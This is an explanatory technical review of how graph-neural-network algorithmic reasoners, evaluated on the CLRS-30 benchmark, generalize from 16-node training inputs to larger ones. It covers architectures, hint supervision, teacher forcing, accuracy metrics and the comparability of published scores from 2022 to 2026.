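# How well neural algorithmic reasoners generalize to larger inputs on classical algorithm tasks

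## What is a neural algorithmic reasoner, and how is it tested?

A neural algorithmic reasoner is a neural network trained to carry out a known algorithm, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two points on a map. Most are graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. A graph neural network stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each node and repeatedly updates it by combining it with information from the node's neighbours. Researchers train the network on small inputs, typically of 16 elements or fewer, and then measure its size generalization, which is its accuracy on inputs larger than any in training.

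*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses insertion sort as a controlled setting for studying what a network learns, while acknowledging that the algorithm already solves the problem exactly. A short program can compute the correct answer for an input of any size, so experimenters can generate as much test data as they need and trust the labels. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) adds that experimenters can also choose how far test inputs lie from the training data and target specific corner cases.

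A correct algorithm works at every size. Breadth-first search follows the same rule on a thousand nodes as on ten, so a network that learned the rule exactly from small graphs would also work on large ones. If its accuracy falls as the inputs grow, it learned something else or only an approximation of the rule. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, an early paper in this line of work, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) call this the "programmer" perspective. A human expert can inspect only fairly small graphs by hand, but the resulting algorithm should apply to arbitrarily large ones. The researchers trained their networks on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 100.

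The 2022 benchmark paper acknowledges that a small set of inputs and outputs may not identify the underlying algorithm. For example, many functions sort every list of 16 numbers correctly but fail on some list of 64, and the training answers don't distinguish them from a function that sorts lists of any length. Which function the network learns depends on its design and on whatever else it has to predict on the way to the answer.

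### Encode, process, decode

The usual design has three parts. An *encoder* turns the raw features of the problem into vectors. In the CLRS benchmark the features can belong to a node (a number in a list), to an edge (the length of a road) or to the graph as a whole, and a simple linear map handles each kind:

$$h_i = f_n(x_i), \qquad h_{ij} = f_e(e_{ij}), \qquad h_g = f_g(g)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of node $i$, $e_{ij}$ for those of the edge between $i$ and $j$, and $g$ for those of the whole graph.

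The *processor* then performs one step of computation by message passing. For each pair of neighbouring nodes, a small network $f_m$ computes a message from the two node vectors, the edge vector and the graph vector. Each node merges its incoming messages into one, an operation called aggregation, and a readout network $f_r$ combines the merged message with the node's old vector to give the new one:

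$$m_{ij} = f_m(h_i, h_j, h_{ij}, h_g), \qquad m_i = \bigoplus_{j \in N_i} m_{ji}, \qquad h_i' = f_r(h_i, m_i)$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and $\bigoplus$ is the aggregation, which may be a maximum, a sum, a mean or an attention-weighted average. The aggregation must accept any number of messages, and its result must not depend on their order. Because $f_m$ handles one pair of nodes at a time and $f_r$ one node at a time, the same processor, with the same weights, runs on a graph of any size, as Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*.

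Finally, a *decoder* makes predictions from the new vectors. Often the prediction is a pointer from each node to another node or to itself. To choose the pointers, the decoder computes a score for every pair of nodes, and node $i$ points to the node $j$ with the highest score. The network then repeats the cycle, running the processor once for each step of the algorithm and carrying the node vectors forward. In the version that Ibarz and colleagues use, each node vector has 128 entries, and the encoder supplies the original input again at every step so the network does not have to preserve it through a long run.

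A neural algorithmic reasoner needs a rule for when to stop. The 2019 design included a termination network, which computed a probability of stopping after every step, and it limited the number of steps to the number of nodes in the graph. The baselines in the CLRS benchmark instead run for as many steps as the reference algorithm took on the same input, in both training and testing. This makes the test easier, because the network never has to detect that it has finished.

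Models also differ in which nodes exchange messages. By default, the CLRS baselines connect every node to every other and flag the edges that belong to the problem. Information can then cross the graph in one step, but the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, from 256 at 16 nodes to 4,096 at 64 and about 2.6 million at 1,600. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) therefore send messages only along the problem's own edges in *SALSA-CLRS*, a benchmark with much larger test graphs.

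### Breadth-first search on five nodes

Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from a starting node, the source. It reaches the source's neighbours first, then their neighbours, and so on. Take five nodes with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, and let node 1 be the source. The input is a single bit per node: 1 for the source and 0 for the rest. At each step a node's bit becomes 1 if it was already 1 or if any neighbour's bit was 1, which is the same as taking a maximum:

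$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \max\left(x_i^{(t)},\ \max_{j \in N_i} x_j^{(t)}\right)$$

The set of nodes reached so far is the algorithm's intermediate state. A recorded intermediate state is called a *hint*, and the full record of one run's inputs, hints and outputs is called a *trajectory*.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hint after step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
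| Hint after step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hint after step 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output: parent pointer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The last row is the final answer. Each node points to its parent, the node from which the search reached it, and the source points to itself. Following the pointers from node 5 gives 5, 4, 2, 1, a shortest path back to the source. Node 3 could also have been node 4's parent, since the search reached nodes 2 and 3 at the same step. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) states that the benchmark breaks such ties in this task by choosing the lowest-index neighbour among those reached one step earlier. The timing of the hints therefore fully determines the parent pointers.

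The update rule matches the processor's equations almost term for term. The message from $j$ is its bit, the aggregation is a maximum, and the readout takes the larger of the old bit and the merged message. At step 1, node 4 receives 0 from each of nodes 2, 3 and 5 and stays at 0. At step 2, it receives 1, 1 and 0 from them, and its bit becomes 1. A graph neural network that passes messages along these edges can therefore represent breadth-first search exactly, for graphs of any size. However, training adjusts the weights until the predictions on small graphs are good, rather than writing this rule into them directly, and the vectors hold continuous numbers where the algorithm has bits.

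### How a list becomes a graph

Sorting has no inherent graph, so the benchmark creates one by making each list element a node, with its value and position as input features. Moving values between nodes would require the network to output exact numbers, so Veličković and colleagues leave the values in place and change pointers instead. Each node points to its predecessor, the element just before it in the current order, and the first element points to itself.

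Their worked example is insertion sort on [5, 2, 4, 3, 1]. Insertion sort takes the elements from left to right and inserts each one into its place among those already sorted. The table gives the predecessor of each element after every insertion.

| State | Order of the list | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 3 points to | 1 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
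| 2 inserted | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 inserted | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 inserted | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 inserted | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the output. The hints are the rows above it and two markers that record which element the algorithm is inserting and where it goes. Each insertion changes at most three pointers, however long the list: those of the moved element, the element that now follows it, and the element that used to follow it. The hard part is finding the slot. The textbook version steps backwards one place at a time, but a network in which every node exchanges messages with every other can compare all the places at once, so the benchmark records the search as a single step. The designers compress other algorithms in the same way, and try to make each hint predictable from the previous one with one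 round of message passing.

Even after compression, longer lists require more steps. A list of 16 elements takes 15 insertions, while a list of 64 takes 63. On the longer list, the network must choose each pointer from four times as many candidates and apply its processor about four times as often, and an error in any step can cause errors in the next.

### Hints, the loss and teacher forcing

Hints can be used as training targets and as inputs. When they are targets, the decoder predicts the next hint after each step, and training penalises the difference from the true one. When they are also inputs, the hint predicted at one step goes back through the encoder at the next. The CLRS baselines use hints in both ways. Minder and colleagues use them only as targets, so the node vectors carry all the information from step to step, which reduces computation.

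The argument for hints is that final answers don't identify the algorithm that produced them. Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort all return the same sorted list, but their intermediate states differ. Training a network to reproduce the states of insertion sort encourages it to learn the rule that leads from one state to the next, and it could in principle apply that rule for as many steps as a larger input requires.

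During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce it. With hints, the loss has two parts, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

Each loss term is cross-entropy when the network predicts pointers or yes-or-no markers, and squared error when it predicts numbers. Implementations weight the terms differently. A plain sum over a 15-step run adds fifteen hint terms to one output term, whereas Ibarz and colleagues average the hint losses over time before adding the output loss, so that the hints from a long run do not outweigh the final answer. No-hint training drops the hint terms and uses only inputs and final outputs. Researchers disagree about whether training with or without hints gives better accuracy on larger inputs.

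When hints serve as inputs, the trainer has to choose whether to feed back the network's predicted hints or the true ones. Suppose that in the five-node example the network fails to mark node 3 as reached at step 1. The network can start step 2 from that faulty prediction, or the trainer can replace it with the true hint, which is called *teacher forcing*. Teacher forcing keeps early mistakes from disrupting later steps during training, but it gives the network little practice at continuing from a slightly wrong state, and at test time the network has only its own predictions.

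The original CLRS baselines use partial teacher forcing, feeding back the true hints with probability 0.5 at each step. Ibarz and colleagues explain that without some forcing, the loss tended to grow without bound along a trajectory when the hints included unbounded numbers such as path lengths. They stabilised training by other means, including smaller initial weights for numerical hints and a cap on the size of each weight update, and then removed teacher forcing altogether. In their tests, teacher forcing significantly hurt performance on sorting and on Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees, but improved it on naive string matching.

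### The CLRS-30 benchmark

Early papers each generated their own data, which made their results hard to compare. In 2022, Veličković and colleagues introduced CLRS-30, a benchmark that takes its name and tasks from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. It is still widely used. For example, *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), which proposes a new encoder, uses it for its experiments and lists the benchmark's two main challenges as the variety of tasks and the jump in input size between training and test.

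The designers started from 94 algorithms and data structures in the textbook and cut the list to 30. They excluded NP-hard problems because the benchmark needs reliable labels on large inputs, and no known method computes exact answers to these problems efficiently at that size. They excluded tasks with numerical outputs because scores would then depend on how a network represents numbers. Shortest-path problems remain because their output is a set of pointers along the paths, and the lengths appear only as hints. The designers also excluded stand-alone data structures, as well as algorithms that need memory beyond the input elements, such as merge sort.

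| Family | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort |
| Searching (3) | Minimum, binary search, quickselect |
| Divide and conquer (1) | Maximum subarray |
| Greedy (2) | Activity selection, task scheduling |
| Dynamic programming (3) | Matrix chain multiplication, longest common subsequence, optimal binary search tree |
| Graphs (12) | Depth-first search, breadth-first search, topological sort, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, Kruskal's and Prim's spanning trees, Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Floyd-Warshall |
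| Strings (2) | Naive string matching, Knuth-Morris-Pratt |
| Geometry (3) | Segment intersection, Graham scan, Jarvis' march |

For each task, the original protocol uses 1,000 training trajectories and 32 validation trajectories on inputs of 16 nodes, and 32 test trajectories on inputs of 64 nodes. Numbers in the inputs come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Most graph tasks use Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which every possible edge appears independently with the same probability. Training lasts 10,000 steps with 32 trajectories per step, so the network sees each training example about 320 times. The test uses the version of the network with the best validation score, which is selected without any inputs larger than those in training.

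Papers differ on the edge probability. The benchmark paper mentions only "a certain edge probability", and Ibarz and colleagues list varying it among their own additions, which suggests that the original data used a fixed value. But Minder and colleagues report that CLRS-30 draws the probability from the range 0.01 to 0.81. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the code. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the same procedure generated the graphs.

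Later work has also changed the training data but kept the same test. Ibarz and colleagues generated new examples throughout training instead of using a fixed thousand, and mixed sizes up to 16 so that the network would not overfit to one size. *FloydNet* (2026), a paper on a newer graph architecture, notes that the benchmark's code supports both a fixed set and continuous generation. With limited training data, that architecture tended to converge too early and generalize worse. A high score under continuous generation still shows that a model handles larger inputs, but not that it can learn to do so from a thousand examples.

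### Two ways to count a correct answer

CLRS-30 reports a *node-level score*, the share of individual output elements that the network predicts correctly. The score is calculated as micro-F1, which for pointers is the percentage of nodes that point to the right place. *Graph accuracy*, a stricter measure, is the share of instances in which every output element is correct. If a network makes one mistake in the five-node search, giving node 4 the parent 3 instead of 2, its node-level score is 80% and its graph accuracy is zero.

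In that example, the benchmark marks the pointer from 4 to 3 wrong even though it lies on a shortest path, because only the answer selected by the tie-breaking rule counts as correct. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) instead trains the network on the distribution of answers that a randomised version of the algorithm produces, then checks whether the network's answer is valid. Node-level scoring does not work in that setting, because if [0, 1] and [1, 0] are both correct, then [1, 1] matches a correct solution in each place but may still be wrong as a whole. Ties are rarely a problem for tasks with random real-valued edge lengths, since two paths almost never have exactly the same length.

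The gap between per-node accuracy and whole-instance accuracy widens as inputs grow. If each of $n$ nodes is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole instance is right with probability $p^n$.

| Probability that a node is right | Whole instance right, 16 nodes | 64 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.85 |

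A network that is 99% accurate per node gets more than four in five small instances entirely right, but only about half of 64-node instances. At 1,600 nodes, it makes 16 mistakes on average and gets one instance in ten million entirely right. To get half of the 1,600-node instances entirely right, it would need a per-node accuracy of about 99.96%.

Real errors are not independent, so graph accuracy can be higher or lower than independence would predict. If a network gets every node wrong on one instance in a hundred and is perfect on the rest, both metrics are 99% at every size. If it makes exactly one mistake in every 64-node instance, its node-level score is 98.4% and its graph accuracy is zero. A published node-level score could come from either pattern or anything between them, which is why Minder and colleagues warn that node metrics can mislead and report both metrics.

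Measured values for one task are close to the independent case. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* reports both metrics for Bellman-Ford, the shortest-path algorithm, after standard CLRS training, using 64 graphs of each size and averaging over five runs. At 16 nodes, the node-level score was 0.99 and graph accuracy was 0.91. At 64 nodes, the node-level score was 0.98 and graph accuracy was 0.21. If node errors were independent, a per-node accuracy of exactly 0.98 would give a graph accuracy of 0.27, or between 0.20 and 0.38 allowing for rounding.

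## How much accuracy is lost at four times the training size?

The best models of 2026 keep most of their accuracy when inputs grow from 16 elements to 64. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports an average node-level score of 97.04% over the thirty CLRS-30 tasks, with a separate network for each task, the same settings for every task, and no hints. A single network trained on all thirty tasks averages 97.20%. Choosing a design for each task raises the average to 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results, so the two lower figures are more reliable. The previous best average, 96.64%, came from *FloydNet*. The first baselines, in 2022, averaged about 50%.

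| Model | Year | Average at 64 nodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-passing network | 2022 | 51.02% | Hints, 1,000 fixed examples per task |
| Pointer graph network | 2022 | 52.31% | Hints, 1,000 fixed examples per task |
| Triplet-GMPNN | 2022 | 75.98% | Hints, new examples throughout training |
| Triplet-GMPNN, later runs | 2026 | 83.63% | Baseline for ReNAR |
| ReNAR | 2026 | 87.11% | Hints, extra training target for the encoder |
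| M-ReNAR | 2026 | 88.41% | As ReNAR, best of five masking settings |
| GraphIR | 2026 | 89.21% | Architecture found by search on one task |
| FloydNet | 2026 | 96.64% | Hints on ten of the thirty tasks |
| Mohsenvand's general block | 2026 | 97.04% | No hints |

These are means of node-level scores, so even a model near 97% can get most whole instances wrong.

### The first baselines

Veličković and colleagues compared five processors. The message-passing network connects all nodes to one another by default and takes the maximum of the incoming messages, since a sum did worse on every task. A graph attention network replaces the maximum with an attention-weighted average. A pointer graph network sends messages only along edges that the input or the current hints mark as relevant. A memory network treats edges as stored records that the nodes look up. Deep Sets, the simplest, has no communication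 between nodes during processing.

The message-passing network scored over 90% on nearly every task at 16 nodes, but its scores were much lower at 64 nodes.

| Task | 16 nodes | 64 nodes | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.00% | 99.89% | 0.1 |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.48% | 92.01% | 7.5 |
| Activity selection | 93.89% | 80.66% | 13.2 |
| Bridges | 100.00% | 72.69% | 27.3 |
| Articulation points | 100.00% | 50.91% | 49.1 |
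| Binary search | 94.19% | 36.83% | 57.4 |
| Bubble sort | 94.53% | 5.27% | 89.3 |

Scores on small inputs barely help predict how much accuracy is lost. Three of the tasks have perfect scores at 16 nodes, but their scores at 64 nodes are 99.89%, 72.69% and 50.91%.

The benchmark paper's headline average for this network is 44.99%, lower than the 51.02% in the first table, because it gives the eight families of algorithms equal weight. Maximum subarray, the only task in its family, therefore counts as much as all twelve graph tasks together. By the same method, the pointer graph network averages 50.84% and Deep Sets 42.72%.

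| Family | Deep Sets | Memory network | Message passing | Pointer graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and conquer | 12.48% | 13.05% | 20.30% | 65.23% |
| Dynamic programming | 66.05% | 67.94% | 65.10% | 70.58% |
| Geometry | 64.08% | 45.14% | 73.11% | 61.19% |
| Graphs | 37.65% | 24.12% | 62.79% | 60.25% |
| Greedy | 75.47% | 53.42% | 82.39% | 75.84% |
| Searching | 43.79% | 34.35% | 41.20% | 56.11% |
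| Sorting | 39.60% | 71.53% | 11.83% | 15.45% |
| Strings | 2.64% | 1.51% | 3.21% | 2.04% |

No processor was best on every type of task. The memory network had the lowest score on graphs and by far the highest on sorting, where the message-passing network scored only 11.83%. Deep Sets, whose nodes never exchange messages, also sorted better than the message-passing network. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the extra freedom of a fully connected network makes it easier to overfit to details of the training inputs, such as their size. The bubble sort results fit that explanation, since Deep Sets did worse than the message-passing network at 16 nodes (81.51% against 94.53%) but much better at 64 (50.73% against 5.27%).

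All the processors failed on the string tasks, which are slightly larger than the rest, with 20 characters in training and 80 in the test. The message-passing network scored 3.21%, not much better than the roughly 1% expected from choosing among 80 characters at random.

### Triplet-GMPNN

Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues raised the 30-task average to 75.98% with a gated message-passing network called Triplet-GMPNN. They changed the processor, decoder and training procedure together. The number of tasks above 90% rose from 6 to 11, and the number above 60% rose from 15 to 24.

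The triplets address a mismatch between node vectors and algorithms that store a value for every pair of nodes. Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest distances between all pairs, is the clearest case. It repeatedly asks whether the route from $i$ to $j$ gets shorter by going through some third node $k$:

$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min\left(d_{ij},\ \min_k\,(d_{ik} + d_{kj})\right)$$

A processor that updates only node vectors has no natural place to keep $d_{ij}$. Ibarz and colleagues therefore compute a small vector for every triple of nodes and take the maximum over the third node to get a vector for the pair:

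$$t_{ijk} = \psi(h_i, h_j, h_k, e_{ij}, e_{ik}, e_{kj}, g), \qquad h_{ij} = \phi\left(\max_k t_{ijk}\right)$$

Here $\psi$ and $\phi$ are small learned networks, $h_i$ is a node vector, $e_{ij}$ an edge vector and $g$ the graph vector. A 64-node graph has 262,144 triples, so the model uses only 8 numbers for each triple, and $\phi$ expands the result for each pair to 128. Performance on Kruskal's algorithm also improved, which the researchers had not expected. They presume that access to triples makes it easier to sort edges by length.

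The gate handles the opposite problem, which is that a standard processor rewrites every node at every step while most algorithms change only a few. The gate $g_i$ (a separate quantity from the graph vector above) mixes the new vector with the old one:

$$\hat h_i^{(t)} = g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t)} + \left(1 - g_i^{(t)}\right) \odot h_i^{(t-1)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate's bias starts at −3, and its output passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gate is therefore about 0.05 when training starts, so a node keeps about 95% of its old vector unless the network learns to open the gate.

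For sorting, the change to the decoder rules out a common invalid answer, in which two elements point to the same predecessor. This can happen when the decoder picks each pointer separately, and Ibarz and colleagues found that their early models often did it on large inputs. They closed the list into a ring by making the first element point to the last, so every element has exactly one pointer leaving it and one arriving. Then they applied the Sinkhorn operator, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the matrix of pointer scores until each sums to 1.

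For example, suppose there are two pointers and two targets, with positive scores of 8 and 2 for the first pointer and 6 and 4 for the second. Rescaling the rows gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), so both pointers go to the first target. Rescaling the columns and then the rows again gives about (0.63, 0.37) and (0.39, 0.61), so the second pointer moves to the second target. The model runs 10 rounds of rescaling in training and 60 in testing.

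The researchers also changed the training. They generated new examples throughout, cycled the sizes through 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16, and varied the edge probability. The original data had fixed that probability at 0.5 for most graph tasks and at 0.2 for articulation points, bridges and Kruskal's algorithm. In string matching, the training pattern had always been 4 characters long, and the new data varied its length from 1 to 8. The researchers also replaced evenly spaced position values with random ones. Eleven tasks had included a hint that never changed during a run, so they turned it into an input to keep the network from memorising it. They also fed predicted hints back as probabilities instead of hard choices, which lets the training signal pass through them to earlier steps.

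Ibarz and colleagues measured these contributions by removing the improvements one after another from a network trained on all thirty tasks at once. Bringing back teacher forcing hurt performance most, which they attribute to the mismatch it creates between training and testing. Hard hints hurt performance on sorting and naive string matching. The gate significantly raised the average for networks trained on one task but hurt the network trained on all thirty, so they left it out of that network. The same changes also raised the pointer graph network's average over families from 50.84% to 69.31%, so the gains were not limited to one processor.

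### More examples, or better ones

Triplet-GMPNN had unlimited training data as well as a better design. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of more data separately in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, training without hints. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raised average accuracy at 64 nodes from 60.93% to 69.23%. Adding their other changes, including a new encoding of node positions and a processor that combines message passing with attention over pairs of nodes, raised it to 74.33%.

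A gain of eight points from data alone suggests that part of the early loss came from training sets that fit more than one algorithm. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of trees, on which breadth-first and depth-first search return the same parent pointers, so a network trained on trees could learn either. Random graphs cause a milder version of the problem. With 16 nodes and an edge probability of 0.5, a node has 7.5 neighbours on average and rarely far more or fewer. A thousand such graphs therefore resemble one another, and may not include the unusual ones that would distinguish a correct rule from a nearly correct one.

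If missing cases are the problem, a few well-chosen graphs should help as much as many random ones. Mohsenvand tested this on strongly connected components, where the task is to group the nodes of a directed graph that can all reach one another. Mohsenvand ran several saved copies of the network on small graphs that differed by one edge at a time, then added the graphs on which the copies gave different answers to the training set. The score at 64 nodes rose from 90.0% to 97.1% over three seeds. Graphs that Mohsenvand designed by hand gave 98.21%. The training sample had limited the score, since the architecture was already capable of a much better one.

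### From 76% to 97%

Work on the encoder brought a smaller improvement. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* starts from the observation that the usual loss does not show whether a bad prediction comes from the processor or from an encoder that discarded something the processor needed. The proposed method, ReNAR, adds a second set of decoders that must recover the current state directly from the encoder's output:

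$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_t \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}^{(t)} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{(t)}\right)$$

The first term penalises errors in the next state, the second penalises errors in reconstructing the current one, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. ReNAR also gives the encoder its own graph network and gate. With the usual linear encoder, the reconstruction target brought only marginal gains.

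A variant, M-ReNAR, hides some hint values and trains the encoder to fill them in from the rest. In depth-first search, for example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must be grey, the algorithm's label for a node still in progress, so an encoder that has learned this rule can recover a hidden colour from the times.

| Family | Triplet-GMPNN, 2022 | Triplet-GMPNN, 2026 runs | ReNAR | M-ReNAR |
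|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and conquer | 76.36% | 78.81% | 79.22% | 81.54% |
| Dynamic programming | 81.99% | 86.59% | 88.23% | 87.55% |
| Geometry | 94.09% | 96.21% | 95.83% | 95.83% |
| Graphs | 81.41% | 86.68% | 93.75% | 94.74% |
| Greedy | 91.21% | 92.65% | 93.10% | 94.35% |
| Searching | 58.61% | 61.14% | 58.89% | 61.22% |
| Sorting | 60.37% | 86.52% | 92.13% | 90.51% |
| Strings | 49.09% | 63.40% | 62.70% | 74.72% |

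Most of ReNAR's gain is on graphs, where accuracy on depth-first search rose from about 60% to nearly 100%. Searching and strings did not improve. M-ReNAR's higher figure for strings has a spread of 18.7 points. The M-ReNAR column also reports the best result from five settings for the share of hidden values, which tends to inflate its scores. Training took an average of 0.79 GPU hours for ReNAR and 1.30 for M-ReNAR, compared with 0.52 for the baseline.

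The same model can score differently in different papers. The two Triplet-GMPNN columns share an architecture and the main training settings, yet their averages differ by 7.65 points, more than twice ReNAR's gain over its own baseline. Sorting accounts for nearly half of the difference. One possible reason is the metric, since the 2026 paper describes its score as an average over all hints at each step, while CLRS-30 scores the final output. ReNAR's gain is therefore best measured against its own baseline, from 83.63% to 87.11%, because comparing 87.11% with the published 75.98% would also count the difference between the two Triplet-GMPNN results.

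*GraphIR* (2026) reached a similar average by automated search. A language model proposed changes to a network's design, and an evolutionary procedure kept the designs that did well on depth-first search. The resulting network scored 94.68% on that task, against 47.79% for Triplet-GMPNN. Without further search, the same design averaged 89.21% across all thirty tasks with almost exactly as many parameters as Triplet-GMPNN, so the search probably didn't just find a trick for depth-first search. Without GraphIR's representation of the candidate designs, the same evolutionary tool ended at 62.69%, below the baseline.

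The remaining gain, to about 97%, came from networks built around pairs of nodes. Triplet-GMPNN computes pair vectors at each step but carries only node vectors forward. *FloydNet* keeps a full vector for every ordered pair from layer to layer, and it updates the pair $(i,k)$ by attending over all two-part routes from $i$ to a third node $j$ and then to $k$. This has the same form as a Floyd-Warshall update, except that the network learns how to combine the two parts and how much weight to give each $j$. Mohsenvand uses the same pair structure, but half of the network's channels count and compare the candidate routes instead of averaging them. In both designs, the work per layer grows with the cube of the input size, so going from 16 nodes to 64 multiplies it by 64.

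### Which tasks hold and which long failed

Accuracy on breadth-first search has been close to perfect since the first baselines, and Triplet-GMPNN reached 97.39% on Bellman-Ford, with a spread of 0.19 points. Later models have overcome most of the early failures. The 2022 columns in the next table give the mean and reported spread over three seeds for the message-passing network and ten for Triplet-GMPNN. FloydNet's figures for strings and sorting are for each family as a whole.

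| Task | Message passing, 2022 | Triplet-GMPNN, 2022 | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 91.50 ± 0.50 | 96.05 ± 0.60 | 99.51 (GraphIR) |
| Depth-first search | 6.54 ± 0.51 | 47.79 ± 4.19 | 100 on three seeds (Mohsenvand's cold block) |
| Strongly connected components | 24.37 ± 4.88 | 43.43 ± 3.15 | 97.1 over three seeds (Mohsenvand, with added graphs) |
| Floyd-Warshall | 26.74 ± 1.77 | 48.52 ± 1.04 | Over 95 (FloydNet) |
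| Naive string matching | 3.92 ± 0.30 | 78.67 ± 4.99 | Over 95 (FloydNet) |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 2.49 ± 0.86 | 19.51 ± 4.57 | Over 95 (FloydNet) |
| Insertion sort | 19.81 ± 2.08 | 78.14 ± 4.64 | Over 95 (FloydNet) |
| Quicksort | 11.30 ± 0.10 | 64.64 ± 5.12 | Over 95 (FloydNet) |
| Heapsort | 10.94 ± 0.84 | 31.04 ± 5.82 | Over 95 (FloydNet) |

The spreads matter almost as much as the means. Veličković and colleagues state that theirs are standard deviations. Ibarz and colleagues plot standard errors, and if the values in their table are also standard errors, the standard deviation between runs was about three times the listed values. Newer models still vary widely between seeds. Mohsenvand's general block, trained three times on depth-first search and run for 64 steps, got 96.63%, 76.03% and 87.60% of the pointers right. The perfect score in the table comes from a different version, the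 cold block, which passes only the results of comparisons from one step to the next.

Most of the early failures were on algorithms with long runs in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Veličković and colleagues found that their processors did best on tasks with few recorded steps, such as breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and task scheduling, and did poorly on the long runs of depth-first search and the recursion in quicksort and quickselect.

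Breadth-first search is an especially easy test. With an edge probability of 0.5, almost every node in a 64-node graph is either a neighbour of the source or shares a neighbour with it, so the search finishes in two rounds. Most 16-node graphs also take two rounds, so the computation gets no longer when the input is four times larger. Even Deep Sets scored 98.63% on this task.

Depth-first search visits nodes one at a time, so it takes more steps on larger graphs, and a small mistake can spoil the whole answer. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a ring of nodes, where deleting a single edge can reverse every pointer. A network that misreads that edge would get every pointer wrong. Floyd-Warshall has a further difficulty because it needs one stage for each node, and every stage updates a table of distances between all pairs of nodes, which has 4,096 entries at 64 nodes.

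Accuracy can differ widely between algorithms that solve the same problem. Triplet-GMPNN scored 78.14% on insertion sort and 31.04% on heapsort, although the two tasks differ only in the intermediate states the network had to reproduce and the number of steps it ran. Scores were even lower on quickselect, where no 2022 model, including Triplet-GMPNN, exceeded 5%.

The largest remaining errors in Mohsenvand's networks have more specific explanations. Finding strongly connected components depends on cases that are rare in small graphs, as the experiment with added graphs confirmed. String matching needs a count that the network cannot store. For the optimal binary search tree task, the network could represent a solution, but training does not find it. Mohsenvand has not fixed segment intersection, a geometry task on which Triplet-GMPNN had already scored 97.64%.

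### How far the averages can be compared

Differences in training data affect every comparison across years. Triplet-GMPNN trains on up to 320,000 different examples, while the original baselines trained on 1,000. Mahdavi and colleagues gained eight points from more data alone, so the 25-point difference between the first message-passing network and Triplet-GMPNN cannot all be due to the architecture.

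The top scores are hard to compare because some of the networks were trained with hints. By Mohsenvand's count, ten of FloydNet's thirty scores come from such networks. Mohsenvand's general block, which uses no hints, leads FloydNet's published average by 0.4 points and its no-hint runs by 2.2 points. The 2.2-point margin is the better comparison of the two designs because the supervision is the same, while the 0.4-point margin compares the best results each could achieve.

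Scores also depend on which version of a trained network researchers test. The standard rule is to pick the version with the best validation score at 16 nodes, but many versions often tie with a perfect score. On articulation points, Mahdavi and colleagues found that all their architectures scored 100% on small inputs and between 69% and 88% on large ones. On bridges, one network's accuracy on large graphs rose from about 30% to over 90% after its accuracy on small graphs was already almost perfect. Two groups can therefore train the same network and follow the same rule, but publish very different scores because they stopped training at different times.

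This makes small differences between averages hard to interpret. A 12-point difference on one task is enough to produce a 0.4-point lead in an average over thirty tasks, and the general block's three runs on depth-first search were 20 points apart. The evidence for Mohsenvand's shared network is somewhat firmer, since it scored above FloydNet's published average with each of its three seeds. The rise from roughly 50% in 2022 to 97% in 2026 is far too large for any of these differences in procedure to explain.

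## What happens at ten to a hundred times the training size?

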